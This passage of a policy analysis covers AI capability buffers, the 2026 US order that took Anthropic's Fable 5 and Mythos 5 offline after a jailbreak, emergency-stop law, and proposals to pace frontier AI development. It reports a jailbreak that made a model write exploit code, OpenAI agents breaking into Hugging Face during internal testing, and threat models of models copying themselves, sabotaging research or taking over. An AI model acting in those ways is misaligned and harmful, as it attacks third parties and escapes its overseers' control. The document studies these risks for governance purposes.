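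Repairs to open-source software have hardly sped up since. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a June count of 97 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total at 217 by November 2. In the preceding eight weeks, Anthropic had reported 11,813 new findings but recorded only 15 new fixes in its public ledger.

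Many of the findings also need work before anyone can act on them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on October 8 it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic now offers a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Many false reports can make the buffer less useful to a volunteer, since checking them takes time away from repairs.

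The ledger understates the project's results, however, because it leaves out the partners' own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a weaker, public Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes mainly to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. The ledger also misses some open-source repairs. VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

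Attackers had exploited only two of those 442, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. A successful buffer would also produce a low number, since few attackers yet had a comparable model and many of the flaws were still secret. The number will be more informative once such models are widely available.

When other models caught up with Anthropic's Mythos depends on which skill is compared. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details others need to judge this. Anthropic itself says that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws in May. It has a stronger claim to a lead in long attacks, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks.

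The lead over other closed models was short. By May, OpenAI had a similar programme for defenders called Daybreak (The Hacker News, 2026). In July its models broke into Hugging Face, and on September 1 it rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, less than five months after the Glasswing announcement. Defenders therefore had perhaps three to five months before a second company had such a model. However, a closed rival with its own safeguards is much less dangerous than a model anyone can download, and the eight-month estimate for Chinese and open-weight models ends in December.

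### Screening DNA orders

Building biological defences during a buffer is harder than patching software. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers mainly need knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders mainly need manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure, which AI cannot supply quickly. Screening DNA orders partly corrects this imbalance by making it harder for attackers to obtain physical material.

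Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from companies that make sequences to order. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. When it finds a close match, a specialist decides whether the fragment could contribute to a weapon or is a harmless gene that many organisms share. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. It can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

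As of August 2026, no US statute required this screening. Fist and colleagues urged Congress to pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation amendment, part of the American Biotechnology Competitiveness Act, which would require companies to screen customers and orders. They also urged the White House science office to provide the screening framework that Executive Order 14292 had requested in May 2025. Earlier federal rules, which stemmed from President Biden's AI order, directed recipients of research grants to buy from companies that screen, but did not bind private buyers without grants.

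A law would close that gap but leave others. Even if 95% of the market complied, an attacker could order from the remaining 5%, some of which would be abroad. A buyer can also split a sequence among several companies so that none sees enough of it to become suspicious. Laboratories can make short stretches of DNA on their own machines and join them together. Screening that compares orders with known pathogens also works less well on new designs. The AI-designed bacteriophages of August 2026 were harmless to people, but they suggest that working genomes may increasingly differ from anything in a database.

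For known pathogens, the buffer may already have ended. By May 2025 Anthropic's models were close enough to the threshold that the company activated its biological safeguards as a precaution. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail by eight months in biology as they do in general, they reached the same level around January 2026. Those models may not be dangerous, but if they are, the buffer ended then, and Congress was still considering a screening requirement at least seven months later.

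### Theft, favoured firms and dangers inside the laboratory

Theft of a model's weights can end a buffer in a day. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. Each additional organisation that holds the weights gives thieves another target, which is a reason to give defenders access through the developer's servers instead. Safeguards offer little protection after a theft because, as Leicht points out, whoever has the weights can train the safeguards out of the model.

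Restricted access also favours the firms that receive it. A security company with early access to Mythos can offer its customers protection that an excluded competitor cannot, and a small hospital may have neither the staff to apply for access nor the money to keep using the model once its credits run out. Products that give customers the fixes without access to the model spread the benefit more widely. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security extends the benefit to volunteers, although paying for AI use does not directly add people to check the results.

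Governments can make access even less predictable. Leicht writes that, besides the order that temporarily took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, the US administration stopped an expansion of Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. Officials made these choices without a specific law to guide them. Leicht fears a system in which secret guidance determines who may use the best models, and wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators to share the authority. An access programme would be fairer if it published its eligibility criteria, gave rejected applicants a reason and a way to appeal, and set a date for reviewing each restriction.

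Some dangers do not depend on a capability spreading, so they leave no time to adapt. Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument for buffers. Restricting customer access would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them. But society has no comparable fix for a model that can defeat any outside defence, or for automated research that produces such a model within one company. In those cases, protection has to come from the developer's internal controls and from someone's ability to stop the model.

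## Stopping a dangerous model at short notice

An emergency stop withdraws a model from its users, or halts its training or internal use, before anyone fully understands how dangerous it is. Cutting off a model that runs on the developer's own servers is technically simple. Most of the delay comes from deciding to do it, so an emergency arrangement has to settle six questions beforehand.

| Question | What can go wrong if nobody has settled it |
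|---|---|
| Who detects the problem? | A warning stays with one team, as it did at OpenAI in May 2026 |
| Who decides? | On-call staff let a dangerous run continue, or agencies make conflicting demands |
| Under what law? | The company refuses, or complies and then wins in court |
| What exactly stops? | Customers lose a model that keeps running inside the company |
| Who receives notice? | Hospitals, banks and allied governments lose a tool without warning |
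| What allows a restart? | The stop ends through bargaining, whether or not the danger has passed |

To avoid a hasty restart like OpenAI's after the July outage, a company could let any on-call engineer stop a model run but require a senior safety officer to approve resuming it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government is the only one known to have forced a frontier model offline. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anyone could use Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, while only a few Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

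Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from all customers worldwide.

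The administration's legal reason differed from its public one. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but did not mention cybersecurity or the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said publicly that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

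Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers who had the Amazon report could repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

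Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. This letter covered all foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. It could cover people in the United States because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

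Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking individual users would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model through other companies' software, which may send requests automatically. So a single American business account could serve foreign employees Anthropic doesn't know about.

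### The terms for lifting the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials had also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

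By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

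Under the other terms, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and later models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

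OpenAI was the next company affected. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its participation as voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor face consequences for refusing a request.

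CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The administration then cleared a general release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the release was set for July 9, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had accepted the delay but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

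### A fast stop without published criteria

The June order shows that a government can use an existing law to take a frontier model away from the public within hours, whereas a new statute takes a year or more. That speed depended on Anthropic obeying an order it thought unjustified and on its having the only copies of the model. These conditions may not hold next time.

Nobody outside the administration knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Six days after the order, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, who had tested Fable, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what would justify lifting the order, and who would decide. A government with an emergency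 plan could have answered most of these questions before June 12.

The standard matters because probably no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that if any narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is now drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

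- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it allows
- how little effort an attack needs
- how easily others can find the technique

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same things. A government could make it a rule to stop a model only if a jailbreak gives attackers a serious ability they cannot get elsewhere. But the government's own testers should do the scoring, because the companies drafting the scale are also the ones whose models could be stopped.

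A mistaken stop can do damage. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal weakened US allies' cyber defences. Even the first American institutions to regain access went 14 days without Mythos 5, about 6% of an eight-month adaptation buffer, although Anthropic's older models remained available. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global AI governance.

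The order also did little to control how Anthropic used the models internally. It barred foreign employees, but American citizens and permanent residents at the company could legally keep using both models, let them run as agents, or have them help build a successor. Rozenshtein notes that excluding foreign staff might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce restored access for foreign staff on June 26, making them among the first to get it back. Restricting access by nationality makes some sense for a model that might help foreign spies, but it offers no protection against a model that acts on its own.

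The break-in at Hugging Face exposed this gap. It began on July 10, the day after GPT-5.6's planned general release, and involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had just cleared. The other was an unreleased OpenAI prototype, which OpenAI itself later shut down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access. An emergency order aimed at loss of control would have to require steps like these, and also suspend any copies running as agents and any training that depends on them.

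### What US law allows

The legality of the June order depends largely on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

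Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a slow release, because users can distil it. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible basis, because controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might therefore be an export. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but it justifies banning all foreign use only if the safeguards cannot block those answers, and whether they could was in dispute.

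The regulation Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly, because it concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Other legal powers were no better suited. One company sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

| US legal power | What it might stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Sending weights abroad or giving them to foreign staff; possibly remote use | Remote use may not be an export; the rules exempt widely published software |
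| Placing model weights on the export control list | Transfers of weights | Needs a new rule; the administration withdrew the previous one in May 2025 |
| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions with foreigners, including some cloud services | The act protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| Executive Order 13873 on communications technology | Technology from foreign adversaries | Written for imports, and officials must identify the adversary |
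| Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 | Foreign remote use of controlled technology | Needs enactment, and would not cover use by Americans |

All these powers deal with foreigners or foreign technology. None clearly lets the government stop an American company from training a dangerous model with American staff, even though a loss-of-control emergency could begin during such training. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market, but the AI Act's exemption for research may also put internal work outside its authority. A new statute would therefore have to cover a model's training and internal use explicitly.

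### Emergency plans in China and at RAND

China has done more than the United States to fit AI into its general system for disasters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidance on emergencies involving generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidance follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what companies and governments could do in each.

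| Phase | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Tie safeguards to capability thresholds; set up channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspend or restrict public and internal access; fix the fault; report it |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise the rules; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

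The authorities arrange these phases as a loop, so that lessons from one emergency shape preparation for the next. The June order dealt almost entirely with response. Commerce sent it without a published severity scale, and Anthropic and its partners began drafting one only afterwards. The Chinese scheme is weak because the measures in the table are largely proposals, and existing rules mostly concern illegal content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases and concede that response and recovery need further work, so it remains unclear who in China could order a developer to stop an internal training run, or how quickly.

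A 2025 RAND report by Somani and others addresses loss of control, where the AI system itself may be the intruder. According to Zhang and colleagues, the report sets out procedures, mainly for Western institutions, for detecting such an event, escalating the warning and containing the system. If a model has copied itself elsewhere, the developer cannot contain it alone. Companies that rent out computing power would have to search their machines for copies and cut off the hardware those copies need.

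These companies would need to know in advance what to look for and whose instruction to obey. A cloud company that shuts down a customer's machines by mistake may face a lawsuit, and one that waits for a court order may give the model days to spread. A government could reduce both problems by naming one office that can issue the instruction and protecting companies that follow it in good faith. The government would also need a way to reach foreign cloud companies, which its orders may not bind.

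### When the weights have spread

Anthropic could withdraw Fable in one evening because customers used it through servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. A developer cannot withdraw published or stolen weights this way. A government can tell websites to remove the files and cloud companies not to run them, but it cannot reach copies on machines it does not know about.

If 10,000 people have downloaded a model, a hundred will still have it even if 99% delete it when the government asks. Those hundred will probably be the people least willing to cooperate, and any of them can make more copies. The exemption for widely published software, which gave Anthropic at most an arguable defence, would probably cover openly published weights much more clearly.

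A government can still limit use by organisations it controls. In early 2026, after the open-source AI agent OpenClaw became popular in China, regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. Such a restriction protects those organisations from software they run themselves, but it does not protect anyone from an attacker who uses the same program.

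Even when a model stays on its developer's servers, customers can save its answers and use them to train other models (distillation). Customers had access to Fable for three days before the order, and anyone who had collected its answers for this purpose could keep them. Testing before release, as with GPT-5.6, avoids this problem, though it would not have caught a jailbreak that researchers found only later.

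### Preventing abuse of emergency powers

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. But two weeks later the administration also held back OpenAI's models, though it had no comparable dispute with that company. The motive remains unclear, and because Commerce published no standard, outsiders had little way to check whether it had treated the two companies alike.

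The power to stop a model gives officials leverage even when they do not use it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the risk of another shutdown could be a concern for Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may give way on matters unrelated to safety. Officials with unlimited discretion can also decline to stop a favoured company's dangerous model, which could do far more harm than an unjustified recall.

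Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the order, Amodei proposed this power for models that a third-party assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* is more doubtful about government intervention. It warns that companies could influence the process until only a few models pass, but agrees that any intervention should follow predictable rules.

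To keep such safeguards from making the stop too slow to be useful, the law could require more evidence the longer a stop lasts. For example, a statute could let one named official stop a model for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion. To extend the stop, the official would have to give the company a written technical finding from government testers and show that comparable models face the same standard. After 14 days, a judge would have to approve any further extension, reviewing classified evidence in private if necessary. Under this schedule, Commerce would have needed its technical finding by June 15 and a judge's approval by June 26, the day it let the first institutions use Mythos again.

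## Slowing frontier development in one country

Pacing means deliberately controlling when companies develop AI above a stated capability level, without necessarily halting all development. Unlike an emergency stop, which removes one model after a warning, pacing covers every leading developer at once and can begin before anything has gone wrong. A government can suspend training for a time, limit the compute or AI tools that companies use in research, or cap the risk they may take. One country can act alone, but its lead over foreign developers limits how long it can continue.

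### From the 2023 pause letter to Amodei's essays

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra months well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about how stronger systems might fail. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from them, and he thought another year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

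He was persuaded because AI had been drastically speeding up the development of its successors since about that summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable but equally misaligned agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter did not demand an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, identifies three claims in it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace is a good response. IFP considers the first claim uncertain but supported by data, and says the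 other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, several of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes at length:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
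- A "speed limit" stops companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen this waiting period.
- The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

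Anthropic has begun experimenting with a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve later ones. The wait may grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

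Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time such steps would gain. The estimates are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the one for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run while other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks before AI research is fully automatic; 4 weeks before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
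| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer of a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. By Lifland's numbers it gains very little time, but it lets Anthropic learn how to run a waiting period before a law requires a longer one.

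### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four measures that the US government could adopt, starting with the simplest.

A **temporary pause** would stop all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their active compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could generate training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. According to the project, the government could begin a pause with almost no preparation, but the pause is meant as a stopgap until rules exist that let training resume.

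**Minimum compute shares** would let some research continue. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Most obviously, a company could cheat on the customer share by having a friendly firm buy access, generate training data and send the data back. It could also train on its own records of customer use. The rule would ban both practices, and auditors with employee-like access would check for them. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rule.

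The safety share is harder to police because most research improves safety and capabilities together. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would also be reluctant to use their best code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant. The project would start with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions to publication, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked. It recommends piloting a minimum of 5–20% immediately.

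Enforcing compute shares requires outsiders to know how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, classify it by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. A fuller version by Dean and Larsen (2026) suggests a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not improve capabilities. They concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6 units of compute in every 100, a company allowed 5 units for capability research might be using 11, so a very tight limit needs better auditing than a loose one.

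Other kinds of limits also require this information. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any rule about research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

A **limit on model age** would bar companies from using a model in AI research until at least nine months after they finished training it. Customers would normally get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society a chance to see what it can do. The limit would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage research or shape its successor. It would slow progress most if AI were improving very quickly, since a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development would therefore give up little by accepting the limit.

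To enforce the age limit, auditors have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. According to the project, they could learn to do this with practice. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) describes a way to establish when a model's waiting period starts. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and may then use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. The paper proposes a wait of 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90. Changing the weights would change the hash and restart the wait, although a company could still try to have another firm do the research for it. Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can adopt a short wait immediately, but a nine-month rule would need auditors in place before competitors could trust it.

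A **risk ceiling** would cap the estimated chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to a catastrophe. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would each estimate that chance, and the government would use a weighted average. The company would have to stay below the ceiling by slowing down or by any other means, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its agents more closely or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A company under a compute limit gets no credit for such precautions.

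The project's example assumes that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that this regime could reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that means a risk ceiling of roughly 1% per company per month. If the companies' risks are independent, three companies at the ceiling reach a combined risk of 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30 months. The monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the slowdown gets longer, or the extra time adds to the total risk.

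Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessors' judgement to favour one company over another. This option also needs the most preparation of the four. In August the project considered it the best if a government could run it well. But *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), on the project's blog, argues against relying on a related approach, in which a company may deploy a model only if it persuades auditors that the model is safe. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make that argument convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would probably approve dangerous ones. Waiting for the judgement may also leave too little time to stop.

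The project originally advised governments to choose either compute shares or the age limit. By late November, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favoured using both if politically feasible, because a compute limit slows research immediately, while an age limit has more effect later, once AI does much of the research.

### A company with 100 units of compute

In Larsen and Dean's example of how a company might divide its compute today, 64 of 100 units go to capability research. Another 23 go to serving customers and running classifiers that detect misuse, 4 go to other research, and most of the rest are idle. With the minimum shares of 70 and 25, capability research would fall to 5 units. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would improve capabilities as much as another 5 units of capability research. The effective total would therefore be 10 units,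 a 6.4-fold cut from the original 64.

Cutting compute 6.4-fold may slow progress by a smaller factor, because researchers still have ideas and can choose their experiments more carefully. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if people do all the work and their number does not change, the cut slows progress by a factor of 6.4^0.45, or about 2.3.

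AI agents change the result because they run on the same compute as the experiments. If agents do all the work and the company cuts every use of compute in proportion, labour also falls 6.4-fold. The exponents add up to 1, so progress slows 6.4-fold too. The table adds an illustrative case in which progress responds only weakly to compute. It also shows how long a company would take to reach a threshold that is 12 months away at full speed.

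| Response to compute | Exponent | Slowdown | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| People do all the research | 0.45 | 2.3 times | 28 months |
| AI agents do all the research | 1 | 6.4 times | 77 months |

The same rule could therefore gain five months or more than five years, so evidence about the exponent is valuable. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute too. If Tadepalli is right, limits on compute would have more effect than METR's figure suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different model, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But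 that model assumes that software improvements alone cannot drive runaway progress, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI research, by about a year. They expect this delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

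A fixed percentage limit also becomes weaker as companies buy more chips. If the company's total compute doubles every year, 10% of it will equal the original 64 units in about 2.7 years. The regulator could avoid this by lowering the percentage or by setting an absolute limit. Westover suggests one equal to 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

The compute shares also determine whether extra safety work takes compute from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026) compares these options in an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking compute from customers does not affect how soon new capabilities arrive. If the company does the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe in the model still falls from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. If this is right,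 doing more safety research matters more than slowing development.

The result depends on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured well. Also, not every company could reach the 25% minimum by diverting resources from serving customers. The company in the example would need 21 more units to reach it, but uses only 19 to serve customers.

### Slowing only after a threshold

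IFP accepts that pacing may become necessary but would make it conditional. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that activity to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer or society more resilient.

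This is an if-then commitment, so people who disagree about how soon AI will automate research can still accept it. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under its version than it does today. IFP wants to prevent only extreme acceleration, such as daily jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos.

The approach depends on somebody recognising the threshold in time. IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, but a conditional rule has no effect until someone defines the threshold. Anthropic's November declaration relied on expected models without naming any, which shows how unclear it can be whether a threshold has been crossed. A government that adopts IFP's version would need to write the definition and arrange access for auditors before the threshold is close. It could set the threshold low and increase the limits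 in steps, so that a mistaken early trigger does little harm.

The AI Futures Project would start sooner. In August it was confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members disagreed about whether to start immediately, but all supported a moderate trial. In a December post, Lifland favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

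Slowing development early gives regulators practice and avoids the risk that officials will be unwilling to act later. But *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an early halt would freeze development when safety work is less productive and stop people from learning when the critical period will come. It instead proposes controls that a government can adjust: a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. The cap would guard against sudden dangers, while the tax would slow gradual changes that society needs time to adapt to.

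### Would China overtake?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted frontier development. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models and algorithms. If they came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. The pause could lengthen the eventual lead if American companies used it to protect their models from theft, since a more advanced model gives no lasting advantage if China can steal it immediately.

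Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, compute increasingly determines how many researchers a country has and how many experiments they can run. That advantage would survive a slowdown, though Parrack recognises that China could pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, and that export controls on chips could fail.

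These replies support a slowdown only for a limited time. If China's best models are 4 to 8 months behind, for example, the nine-month age limit could leave American companies doing research with weaker models than a Chinese developer under no such limit could use. Greater American compute might make up for the weaker models at first, but a government that imposed the limit would have to keep checking whether it still did.

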